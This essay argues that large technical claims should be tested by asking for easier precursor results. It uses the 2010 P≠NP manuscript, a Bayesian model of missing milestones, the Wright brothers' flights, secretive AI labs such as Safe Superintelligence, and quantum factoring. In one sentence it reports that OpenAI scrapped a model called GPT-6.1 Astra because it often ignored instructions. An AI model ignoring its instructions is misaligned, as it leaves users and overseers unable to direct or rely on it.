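# Asking for intermediate milestones before accepting a large technical claim, and how this applies to claims about AI

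## The demand for earlier steps, and the kinds of claim it applies to

When someone claims to have solved a very hard technical problem, or predicts that a solution is near, specialists often ask which easier problems the same method has already solved. They ask this in mathematics, engineering and artificial intelligence (AI), wherever fully examining a claim takes experts days or weeks and many claims turn out to be wrong. A *leap claim* is a claim that someone has solved, or soon will solve, a problem far beyond those publicly known to be solvable. A *precursor* is an easier achievement that should come before the claimed one if the claim is true. A precursor becomes a *milestone* when someone publicly states it as a pass-or-fail test for a method or system.

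### The P≠NP manuscript of August 2010

On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, e-mailed several researchers a 103-page manuscript that he offered as a proof that P≠NP. Such a proof would settle what MIT News' *3 questions* described as the most important outstanding question in computer science. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or its cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly, whether or not it can find one. The standard example is 3SAT, which is like choosing party guests under a set of conditions. Each condition lists three possibilities and requires at least one of them, such as "Alice comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays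 away." Checking a finished guest list is quick, but nobody has found a method that quickly produces a valid list, or shows that none exists, for every set of conditions. 3SAT is also *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but the question is still open as of December 2026.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist then at MIT, was on holiday when he received the manuscript. He had not studied it in detail or found an error in it, but by Monday he had publicly offered, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, to add $200,000 of his own money if Deolalikar won the Clay prize. He could not comfortably afford that sum. Aaronson stood to win nothing, though people called the offer a bet.

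Over the following week, specialists criticized the manuscript in detail, mostly on the blog of the theorist Richard Lipton. Once they broadly agreed that the proof had failed, Aaronson published the reasons for his early doubt in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, a checklist for deciding whether such a manuscript is worth reading. The first four signs concern easier problems.

Sign 1 is that the author cannot immediately explain why the argument fails for 2SAT and XOR-SAT, two close relatives of 3SAT that computers solve quickly. Aaronson thought this was probably the most important sanity check in the history of such claims, and he was fairly sure it had refuted every attempt he had seen. Sign 2 extends the check to all known techniques for writing fast algorithms. One of these, linear programming, finds the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. Every problem it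 solves efficiently is in P, so an argument that would place such a problem outside P is wrong. Aaronson knew of only one research programme, Ketan Mulmuley's geometric complexity theory, that seriously aspired to meet this standard.

Sign 3 is that the paper proves no weaker results along the way. Aaronson put P≠NP dozens of steps beyond anything that theorists could prove in 2010. They could not even prove that the time needed to solve SAT, the general form of 3SAT, grows faster than the length of the input. He argued that somebody with a method for reaching step 40 should also have results for steps 1, 2 and 3. Sign 4 is that the proof does not include weaker results that were already known. Theorists had proved that certain restricted kinds of circuit, such as those with a fixed number of layers, cannot solve particular problems efficiently. P≠NP implies these results, in at least one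 version, so a reader should be able to see roughly where they appear in the proof.

The remaining signs are that the work isn't divided into lemmas and theorems, lacks a coherent overview, depends on a branch of logic in which tiny differences of encoding have large effects, and is celebrated prematurely.

Aaronson wrote the list after he knew the outcome, so it is weaker evidence of foresight. He had earlier published a more general list of ten signs that a mathematical breakthrough is wrong, but Deolalikar's paper showed few of them, as Gasarch noted in *My last post on the alleged P NE NP paper* (2010). The test that exposed the flaw in 2010 was the narrower one about easy relatives of 3SAT.

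### How 2SAT refutes a proof without finding the error

In 2SAT each condition offers two possibilities instead of three. "Alice comes or Ernie comes" means the same as "if Alice stays away, Ernie comes", and also "if Ernie stays away, Alice comes". A program can write out all these implications and follow the chains. The conditions contradict one another exactly when, for some guest, a chain leads from coming to staying away and another leads from staying away to coming. The work grows modestly with the number of guests, so 2SAT is in P. With three possibilities the method fails, because Alice staying away implies only that Bob or Carol comes, and the program has to try both.

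Suppose somebody offers a proof that 3SAT is not in P, and the proof relies only on properties that 2SAT shares. If "3SAT" is replaced with "2SAT" throughout, each step is as good as it was before, but the conclusion is that 2SAT has no fast algorithm, which is false. The reader therefore knows that at least one step is invalid, without knowing which. Lipton described the general rule in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (2010): a proof is in serious trouble if a slight variation of it would establish something false. He added that there may also be a problem if the variation would settle an open question that is too hard for the proof's method.

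Deolalikar's argument rested on the statistics of random formulas in k-SAT, where each condition offers k possibilities. For large k, and with enough conditions, the solutions fall into a vast number of clusters that lie far apart. He argued that no polynomial-time algorithm could produce a solution space so hard to describe. Asked about 2SAT, he pointed to a real difference: its solutions never enter this clustered phase, whereas those of 9-SAT do. XOR-SAT was harder to distinguish from the hard cases. Its conditions use "exclusive or", which makes them linear equations over 0 and 1, and a computer can solve those in polynomial time by eliminating variables. Yet Cristopher Moore pointed out in the comments on Lipton's *Update on Deolalikar’s Proof that P≠NP* (2010) that its solutions also form exponentially many clusters far from one another.

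Deolalikar replied that his argument does not apply to XOR-SAT because linear equations have a short description. One commenter on Lipton's blog thought this was circular, since k-SAT might also have a short description that nobody has found yet, and the only reason to rule that out was the belief that k-SAT is hard. The mathematician Terence Tao compared the XOR-SAT objection to discovering that, according to its blueprints, a new car would run equally well on tap water. He thought Deolalikar's reply amounted to saying that everyone knows cars cannot run on water.

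Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist, built a version of the test inside k-SAT itself, which Lipton and Regan describe in *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (2010). In simplified form, it takes a formula and one of its solutions and, for every variable that is true in that solution, swaps the variable with its negation throughout the formula. The new formula's solution space is a mirror image of the old one, with the same distances and clusters, but setting every variable to false now satisfies the formula. An algorithm that tries only that assignment solves the new formula at once, so the shape of a solution space cannot by itself make a formula hard.

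Readers also found specific errors. Neil Immerman, whose theorem Deolalikar was using, wrote on 12 August that the manuscript misapplied it and had characterised a class weaker than P. Two days later Tao traced the problem in the statistical part of the argument to a central notion that the manuscript never defined precisely. Deolalikar kept promising a corrected version. A year later, a reader commenting on Lipton (2011) suggested treating Deolalikar's refusal to circulate it as effectively a withdrawal.

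The same kind of test has refuted other papers of varying quality. In 2017 Norbert Blum, a respected researcher, claimed to extend some celebrated 1980s lower bounds for circuits without NOT gates to all circuits. Aaronson, in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP* (2017), explained why this had to fail. Éva Tardos had constructed a function to which the old bounds apply in full, but which circuits with NOT gates compute efficiently. If Blum's proof worked, it would also apply to Tardos's function and show that an easy function is hard. Aaronson stressed that this proved only that there was a mistake somewhere. An anonymous commenter on another site then traced the problem to the proof of the paper's sixth theorem.

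In 2025 a Springer journal published a paper whose main theorem was false in an easy case. The theorem stated that a certain constraint problem with n variables, each taking one of d values, needs more than d^(cn) steps for any constant c below 1, even when each constraint involves only two variables. Williams had published an algorithm more than twenty years earlier that solves this case in about d^(0.8n) steps, as Allender recounts in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem* (2025). This contradicts the theorem when, for example, c is 0.9. The authors objected that the algorithm uses a lot of memory, but their theorem set no limit on memory.

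### Asking for the steps instead of looking for the flaw

A reader can also make the demand as a friendly suggestion to the author. On 10 August 2010, before it was clear whether Deolalikar's proof was correct, Lipton and his colleague Ken Regan proposed some exercises for him. He might use his technique to reprove the known result that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot solve SAT. He might try to separate NP from NL, a class of problems solvable with very little memory. That problem was open, and solving it would have been a major breakthrough in itself. Or he might prove that some explicit problem needs a circuit of more than 5n gates for an input of n bits, which would also have been new. Lipton and Regan wrote that even an old result proved by the new method would build confidence.

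One commenter thought this was bad advice for the author, because someone who has a proof of P≠NP and publishes only the early steps risks letting a rival complete the proof and take the credit. That may be a reason to withhold the early steps at first, but it does not explain why they were still missing here after the full claim was public.

Which steps count as early also depends on the state of the field. Aaronson's 2010 list of missing weaker results included a separation between two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers calculate large determinants quickly. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published independent AI-written proofs of a 1979 conjecture, VP≠VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*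 (2026). NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that, by this theorem, no scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. This implies the separation on Aaronson's list, because anyone who could rewrite a permanent as a moderately larger determinant could compute it quickly. The theorem does not imply P≠NP, but Aaronson responded that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P≠NP might not be far off. A new P≠NP manuscript now has a smaller gap to close than Deolalikar's had in 2010, and critics should take that into account.

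The general principle is that a method that solves a problem far beyond the known frontier should usually solve some easier problems too. If nobody can point to any, the claimant owes an explanation.

William Gasarch had doubted the manuscript from the start because so little progress had come before it, but he was not certain that this inference was justified. In his post, he asked whether any serious problem in mathematics had ever been solved suddenly after no progress at all, and whether anyone could recognise progress towards P≠NP before the proof existed.

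### Four things that people call an easier step

Much disagreement about the principle comes from the word "easier", which covers at least four different relations between a precursor and the claimed achievement.

A *weaker consequence* is a result that follows logically from the claimed one. For example, a proof of P≠NP would also prove P≠PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, so if P were equal to PSPACE, P would also equal NP.

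A *smaller instance* is the same task at a reduced size, as when sceptics ask whether a quantum computer has factored 21 before they worry about it factoring a 600-digit number. A *component measure* is a quantity on which the final success depends, such as the error rate of the quantum computer's basic operations. The remaining candidate is a task that is easier for humans. For example, someone who hears that an AI system has proved a research theorem may ask whether it can also count the chairs in a photograph.

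Only the weaker consequence follows by logic alone, as P≠PSPACE follows from P≠NP. The other three depend on facts about the world. Whether a small version of a task comes much sooner than the full one depends on how the machine works. An error rate matters only given some theory of how errors add up. What people find easy reflects human brains and schooling, which a machine need not share.

The guarantee also covers only what is true, not the order in which people discover it. A correct proof of P≠NP could contain P≠PSPACE as a one-line corollary on its last page, with no earlier paper by the same author and no trace of a step 1. Sign 3 therefore also assumes, based on experience, that a method strong enough for the whole problem would normally have produced something on the easier ones first, and that its author would have noticed. Signs 1 and 2 don't need this assumption. For example,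 an argument that would prove 2SAT hard is wrong however it was discovered.

### What kind of claim, and what kind of acceptance

Deolalikar's claim concerned a finished result, a manuscript that anyone with the training could examine line by line. Claims of this sort allow a *direct check*, an inspection of the claimed result itself rather than of the claimant's earlier successes. If the result passes, the precursors are unnecessary. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians complained that they could learn very little from the 166-page proof, but they believed it to be correct. Their confidence rested on the proof rather than on earlier results, although such results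 existed, since human mathematicians were already closing in on a solution.

A *capability claim* is a claim that an AI system can reliably do a kind of task, not just that it has done it once. The evidence is a record of performance rather than a single object to inspect, so the details of the record matter. In October 2024, news outlets reported that an AI model from Meta had solved a century-old problem about whether systems such as a swinging pendulum stay stable. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that the model found the required functions for 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms, and needed a lot of human help. That was a real advance, but a success rate of one in ten does not support the claim that a system can do the task reliably.

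The record can also be misleading about what a system did. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. So the useful earlier steps for a capability claim are graded, repeated tests, with a clear account of what the system did in each.

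A forecast offers no result to inspect yet. Late in 2025 Tao told Live Science that within a few years AI systems would sweep through thousands of mathematical conjectures, and that a few of those they solved might be quite high-profile. The only evidence for such a forecast is the trend in precursors and some theory of where the trend leads, so the demand for earlier steps matters most here. It is also easiest to misuse here, because a forecaster does not claim that the steps already exist. If they are missing today, that counts far more against a forecast for next year than against one for the next twenty years.

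How hard to press also depends on what kind of acceptance the claimant is asking for. The least a claimant can ask is that experts read the paper, and Aaronson's list helps them decide whether to do so. During the 2010 episode, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo wrote on Lipton's blog that he was distressed that so many people were spending so much time on the paper, when two or three other claimed solutions had appeared in the same month. Tao answered that one shared discussion had probably taken less effort than dozens of experts each reading the paper alone. Claims have become more frequent since then. Aaronson says that the nonsense proofs he used to receive every week now come every day, and three leading computer science journals allow an author only one submission on P versus NP in any 24 months. A rough filter is good enough for deciding what to read, because an author whose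 correct paper is wrongly turned away can come back with the missing explanation, and the loss is mostly delay.

The filter alone usually can't settle whether a paper is right. Blum's paper passed many of the obvious checks and was wrong. A paper that proves no weaker results might still be right, and Aaronson granted in 2017 that P≠NP could have a surprisingly short proof. A missing step should lower a reader's confidence by an amount that depends on how likely the step would have been to appear if the claim were true. The check shows that an argument is wrong only when the argument would also prove something false, as with 2SAT.

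Whether to act on a claim is another separate decision, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on how likely the claim is. A bank may sensibly start replacing its encryption while its own experts still doubt that anyone will soon build a machine to break it. Aaronson acted on his scepticism when he made his offer, which put his savings at risk for no financial return. Within days he judged it counterproductive. People who distrusted his motives learned nothing from it about the proof, and he wrote in the *Eight Signs* post that he should probably have stated his reasons at the start.

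## When a missing step is evidence against a claim

In 2010 Aaronson doubted Deolalikar's proof partly because it established nothing easier along the way. An argument of this kind has three premises:

1. If the claim were true, the claimant would probably have reached the step by now.
2. If the claimant had reached it, outsiders would probably know.
3. When claims like this one are false, outsiders usually see no such step.

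If all three premises hold, not seeing the step makes the claim less likely. Critics tend to argue for the first premise and assume the other two.

### How each premise can fail

A claim can be true even if the step a critic expects is missing. One idea may solve a whole problem, with the easier results following afterwards, or a forecaster may not expect the step until next year. Critics can also pick the wrong step. In 2022 the physicist Nikita Gourianov wrote in the *Financial Times* that nobody had yet demonstrated a convincing way to overcome the errors in quantum computers. Aaronson's *That Financial Times QC skepticism piece* replied that theorists had known the strategy since the 1990s. It required basic operations five to six orders of magnitude more accurate than anything then achievable, and engineers had since gained about three of those orders. A reader waiting for a useful quantum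 computation would have missed that progress in accuracy.

The usual objection to the second premise is that outsiders know too little. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most people who comment on it have only average knowledge. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima. Anyone who had looked for public precursors in 1944 would have found few and wrongly concluded that atomic weapons were not close.

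However, these examples are all successes. Secret projects that failed rarely made headlines, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. So the argument is a good reason not to rely on public silence, but it does not make any particular secret claim more likely to be true.

The third premise fails when mistaken work also produces real early results or, like Blum's paper, passes many of the usual checks. A claimant may also report a *false pass*, a milestone recorded as met even though the ability it was meant to show was absent. If false claims often come with a visible step, the step does little to distinguish them from true ones.

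### Putting numbers on a missing step

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

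Let r be the probability that the claimant has reached the step by now if the claim is true. Let v be the *visibility*, the probability that outsiders know about the step if the claimant has reached it. If the claim is true, outsiders see the step with probability r·v, so they don't see it with probability 1 − r·v.

Suppose a reader initially gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, the claimant would almost certainly have reached the step, so r is 0.95. The claimant works in the open, so v is also 0.95. The chance of seeing no step is then 1 − r·v, or about 0.10, if the claim is true, and 0.95 if it is false. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.10. The odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:88, which is a probability of about 1%.

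Now suppose the claimant is secretive and v is only 0.2. Even if the claim is true, outsiders see no step 81% of the time, not much less than the 95% they would expect if it were false.

| What outsiders see | v | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step, open claimant | 0.95 | 0.10 | about 1% |
| No step, secretive claimant | 0.2 | 0.85 | about 9% |
| A step, open claimant | 0.95 | 18 | about 67% |

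The same lack of reports nearly rules out the claim in the first row but barely counts against it in the second. A low r has the same effect as a low v because the calculation uses only their product. If somebody predicts a success in twenty years and the step had only a 30% chance of happening by now, its absence lowers the claim's probability from 10% to about 8%, even in a completely open field.

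Silence counts against a claim only if r·v is larger than the chance of seeing a step when the claim is false, which is 5% here. That chance also strongly affects how much a visible step supports the claim. If half of all false claims came with the step, its absence would still lower the probability of an open claimant's claim to about 2%, but its presence would raise it only to about 17%. A step that most wrong approaches can also reach is therefore worth asking for, even though reaching it adds little support to the claim.

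If seeing a step would raise the probability of a claim, not seeing it must lower that probability. The drop is tiny when the step was unlikely to show up whether or not the claim is true, so supporters who sometimes say that a step would be strong evidence but its absence means nothing can be nearly right. They can't be in the open example, where the reader should expect, before looking, to see the step about 13.5% of the time. Seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 67%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 1%. Weighted by how often they occur, those two results must average out to the original 10%.

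A critic can multiply the likelihood ratios for ten missing steps together only if the steps would have shown up or stayed hidden independently of one another. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company hides everything it does. Then, if its claim is true, the chance of seeing none of the steps is at least 80%, however long the list is.

The figures above are only illustrative, since nobody can measure r and v to two decimal places. They are mainly useful for locating a disagreement. Two people may agree about the technology but draw different conclusions from the lack of a reported milestone, only because they disagree about whether they would have heard of one.

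### What "extraordinary evidence" leaves out

Many people would explain their doubt about a leap claim by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized this maxim in 1979 while discussing claims of levitation, alien visits and razor blades that stay sharp inside pyramids, but he did not define "extraordinary". In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) traces the idea to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles and compares several definitions.

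The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who published a similar slogan before Sagan, called something extraordinary when it is unexpected. Deming objects that different people expect different things. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the word for an event of low probability, such as drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million balls, the rest white. Bayes' rule applies directly to this definition. Suppose a witness who names the right colour 99 times in 100 reports that the ball was black. The report multiplies the odds by 99, but they started at about one in a million, so the chance that the ball was black is still only about 1 in 10,000. A claim that starts at 10% needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach even odds, while a one-in-a-million claim needs about a million. Deming objects that outside examples like the urn, nobody knows the starting probability.

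Deming prefers David Hume's account, in which a miracle is a conflict between two bodies of experience. If people have seen lead fall a million times, a report that it floated has to outweigh all those observations. On this reading, a claim is extraordinary only if a great deal of evidence supports its exact opposite, so novelty alone is not enough. For example, Deming says that ten million falling stones are no evidence against a flying machine, because stones have neither engines nor wings.

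Deming is right that novelty is not evidence against a claim. But it is too strict to demand that evidence against a claim come from identical cases. A new P≠NP proof differs from every earlier manuscript, but the long record of failed attempts is still a good reason to start with a low probability that it is correct. Similar cases are some evidence, though people will disagree about how similar they are.

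The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence sets how strong the evidence must be, but it doesn't specify what to look for or give a reason to count missing evidence against a claim. Asking for earlier steps does both, and it commits the critic to a claim that others can check. In 2007, a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. They had found layers from that date containing glass and carbon spherules and unusual amounts of iridium. According to Deming, two critics responded with this maxim. A critic who argued from missing steps would have had to name a trace that such an impact should have left, and show that people had looked for it in the right places.

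*Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (Pigliucci and Boudry, 2013) argues that people in disputes about pseudoscience often invoke the burden of proof as a rhetorical gambit. Stating r and v also limits this habit, because the critic then takes on part of the burden.

Intermediate steps can also combine into strong evidence without any single spectacular observation. If a claim starts with a probability of one in a thousand, observing two independent steps, each with a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of the claim, would raise it to about 25%.

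### The Wright brothers and the silence of the newspapers

Orville and Wilbur Wright once made a real claim like Deming's about a flying machine, and many people treated it as extraordinary. In November 1905 they wrote to Captain Ferber of the French army about their flights that autumn near Dayton, Ohio. The longest, on 5 October, had covered almost 39 kilometres. A Paris motoring paper printed the letter, and on 13 January 1906 Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* responded with open disbelief.

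*The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (Van Hare, 2016) reprints much of the article, which contains all the parts of the argument from a missing step. The editors pointed out that Samuel Langley, whose attempt was the best funded in the country, had never successfully launched his man-carrying machine. They added that Dayton was a fairly large town, yet American newspapers had reported nothing. They argued that the American reporter, who "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face", could hardly have missed the flights. In effect, the editors put v close to 1.

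The Wrights had taken many intermediate steps. They had flown gliders, and *Scientific American* itself had published a description of those experiments in 1902. They made their first powered flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in December 1903, the longest covering 852 feet. In 1904 they made 105 flights from a cow pasture outside Dayton, and that September Wilbur flew the first complete circle. Premise 1 was therefore sound, and the mistake was in estimating how visible the steps would be.

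People still disagree about why the Wrights' flights got so little attention. Van Hare blames the brothers' secrecy, but Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, denies that they were secretive. Kelly was their authorized biographer, so he had a reason to take their side, but he gives details that are hard to explain away. Before the first trial of 1904, the Wrights invited all the Dayton and Cincinnati papers, and about a dozen reporters came. The engine misfired, there was hardly any wind, and the machine travelled about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, when the engine was still giving trouble, and none came again.

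After that the brothers flew beside a tram line, a public road and a railway. Passengers who had seen them went to the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why it had printed nothing. Years later its city editor, Dan Kumler, told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it." The managing editor of the *Dayton Journal*, who often rode home on the same tram as the brothers, once asked Orville whether they had really stayed up for five minutes. Orville said they often did, and the editor concluded that it couldn't be news.

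The Wrights did become more guarded after October 1905, when they stopped flying and tried to sell the machine. Science 2.0 notes that during the negotiations they refused to let anyone see a flight without a signed contract. Both accounts can be right about different years. For the years when the brothers made most of their progress, though, disbelief explains the lack of press coverage better than secrecy does. Kelly describes train passengers who saw the machine in the air and decided it must be a new kind of balloon, because they assumed the papers would have mentioned a flying machine. The papers printed nothing because their editors thought flight was impossible. *Scientific American* then took the lack of newspaper reports as evidence that nobody had flown.

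This can mislead anyone estimating v. When a hundred newspapers don't report a step, that looks like a hundred separate observations, but it may come from one shared assumption. If people pass on news of a step only when they already find it credible, then the less credible a claim is, the less visible its precursors will be. It helps to ask who would have had to believe what before the news could spread.

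The editors had also overlooked steps they had seen. On 16 December 1905, four weeks before the doubting article, *Scientific American* had credited the Wrights with a powered flight of more than half a mile and called it the most promising result with an aeroplane to date. A. I. Root, a beekeeper who watched the first circular flight and described the Wrights' work in *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, had sent the magazine an eyewitness account, free to use, but the editor did not use it.

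The Wrights' claim took little effort to check. In December 1905 Henry Weaver, a businessman from Mansfield, Ohio, who had never heard of the Wrights, went to Dayton on behalf of a relative in the French Aero Club. He spoke to a banker's family, all but one of whom had seen the Wrights fly, and to the farmer in the next field, who had also seen them, and left convinced. The editors of Scientific American changed their minds almost as easily. When the brothers sent the Aero Club of America the names of seventeen eyewitnesses, the editors mailed questions to all of them and received eleven replies. On 7 April 1906 the magazine's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reported that the Wrights had made 160 flights averaging a mile each.

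The January article was right to ask for more information, since anybody can claim to have flown, but it gave too much weight to the silence. The US War Department had received many letters from inventors of flying machines and perpetual-motion machines, and it answered the Wrights with stock phrases. In 1905 it told them that it would take no further action until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator. That was a sensible milestone, but the Wrights had already passed it, and the department did not send anyone to look. In 1908 it agreed to pay $25,000 for an aeroplane if it passed set tests, including an hour in the air with a passenger and a speed of 40 miles an hour.

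### AI models that outsiders cannot use

The leading AI companies work with unreleased models, so public products give an incomplete picture of what exists. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it frequently ignored instructions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. The public knows about that model because OpenAI chose to mention it. In October the company released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems at once, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #190*. Someone who counted only public results would have seen none one day and hundreds the next, although the work must have taken longer.

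Whether outsiders would have seen a step depends partly on how long ago a company would have reached it. AI companies compete for customers and usually release a useful model within months, so if an ability would have been commercially valuable and nobody has seen it for two years, it probably doesn't exist. If a company would have reached it only last month, the lack of public results is almost no evidence against it. A missing test score is also stronger evidence against a large claim when the company normally publishes every good score than when it never publishes any.

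An announcement is also weaker evidence than a step that outsiders can examine. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #192* that Google reported its Gemini 4 Carbon model's lead on a new benchmark index before the public could use the model. The score may well have been accurate, but at that point readers had only Google's report and could not try the model on their own problems. An apparent step of this kind is more likely to be seen when the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio in the calculation is smaller.

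Outside testers can raise visibility without a public release if they have access. In early October 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188* that the White House was cutting off access for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had its access back two weeks later. The same issue described a White House accord, signed by the heads of the major companies, that called for evaluators to work inside the laboratories. If that happens, a few outsiders will have a much higher v than everyone else, and the public will depend on what those outsiders are allowed to report.

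In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it had decided to publish its progress on perplexity over time, even though the figures are competitively sensitive. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. Readers would expect a large advance to show up in a published series like this, so silence about one becomes more informative. The series covers only one company, though. OpenAI also wrote that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If a leading company can't see that much of its rivals' work, the public should not assume that it can see more.

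### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is an extreme case because its founders planned to show no intermediate steps. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that SSI's stated plan was to release no products until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly all fields. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" that showed early signs of promise. The company discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn, and job candidates had to put their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals before entering the office.

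Sutskever had a reason for this other than hiding failure. A company without products does not have to compete for customers, and SSI described its approach as scaling "in peace". But the plan also removed the evidence outsiders could have used to judge it. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that SSI published no research for two years. With v near zero, this silence was almost equally likely whether the company was close to superintelligence or getting nowhere. Sceptics who treated it as a sign of failure made the same mistake as *Scientific American* in January 1906. Supporters had no better grounds for confidence, since a policy that hides both failures and successes can't count in the company's favour.

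Sutskever later softened the plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that adding more data and computing power would still bring progress but was unlikely to repeat the leaps of the previous decade. He said AI was returning to an age of research. He also said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it.

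In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested billions of dollars in SSI after gaining rare access to its research. Nvidia said SSI had achieved significant research milestones, and Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Nobody has stated these achievements as public tests, so they are at most precursors that a few people have seen.

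Nvidia's decision is still some evidence, because its engineers can recognize good research. But the company also sells the chips that SSI will use, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* says SSI will probably repay the investment by buying them. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Nvidia would invest if the research was as good as SSI believes, and a 45% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, which would raise the probability of a claim from 10% to about 18%.

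In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said that SSI would release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another SSI investor, said he had access to an unnamed model and called it the most important release of the year. The press guessed that the model was SSI's. Globes also reported an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. As of early December 2026, SSI does not appear to have released a model.

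The lack of a public launch counts heavily against Baker's date, because a launch would be visible almost by definition. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that SSI has found a better way to build AI, because companies postpone launches for many reasons, including problems with safety or cost.

A company can make its progress more visible without giving away its method. The Wrights' list of seventeen witnesses revealed nothing about how the brothers controlled the aeroplane, and most of the witnesses had no stake in the sale. So far, mostly investors have vouched for SSI's research. An evaluator with no shares in the company could choose a test, run it on SSI's premises and publish only whether the system passed. If SSI turned down such an offer without a good reason, outsiders would learn more from the refusal than they have from two years without a product.

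## When the final success has no small version

Unlike Safe Superintelligence, which hides its intermediate steps, quantum computing laboratories publish most of theirs, so critics can point out that nobody has properly factored the number 21 on a quantum computer. By the reasoning above, this missing milestone should be strong evidence against the claim that such machines will break encryption soon. Many specialists think it is almost no evidence, because they reject the first premise, that a laboratory on its way to breaking encryption would have factored 21 by now.

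The dispute is mainly about RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the traffic on the internet. An RSA key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can break the encryption. The product is commonly 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits, which is too large for any ordinary computer to factor. In the 1990s the mathematician Peter Shor worked out how a quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. Quantum computers use *qubits*, physical systems such as single atoms that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits make errors very easily, and factoring a number this large would take a long calculation with almost no errors.

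### The sceptics' case

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, begins his talk *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks* with the record of factoring numbers on quantum hardware. Experimenters first factored a number this way in 2001, when they factored 15. The next record was 21, in 2012. He says all the records since then have been for specially chosen numbers. Even 15 and 21 needed special tricks, such as knowing the factors in advance, and he points out that a dog trained to bark three times would do as well, since 3 is a factor of both.

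Gutmann then draws a line through the two data points. On his graph, quantum machines need about two thousand years to reach what conventional computers can already factor. He calls even this estimate highly optimistic, because there is no evidence that the experiments scale linearly. He would rather call the machines physics experiments than computers, and he compares the field to string theory, which in his view has never produced a testable prediction. He thinks security engineers should first fix the ordinary flaws that attackers use to break into systems every day.

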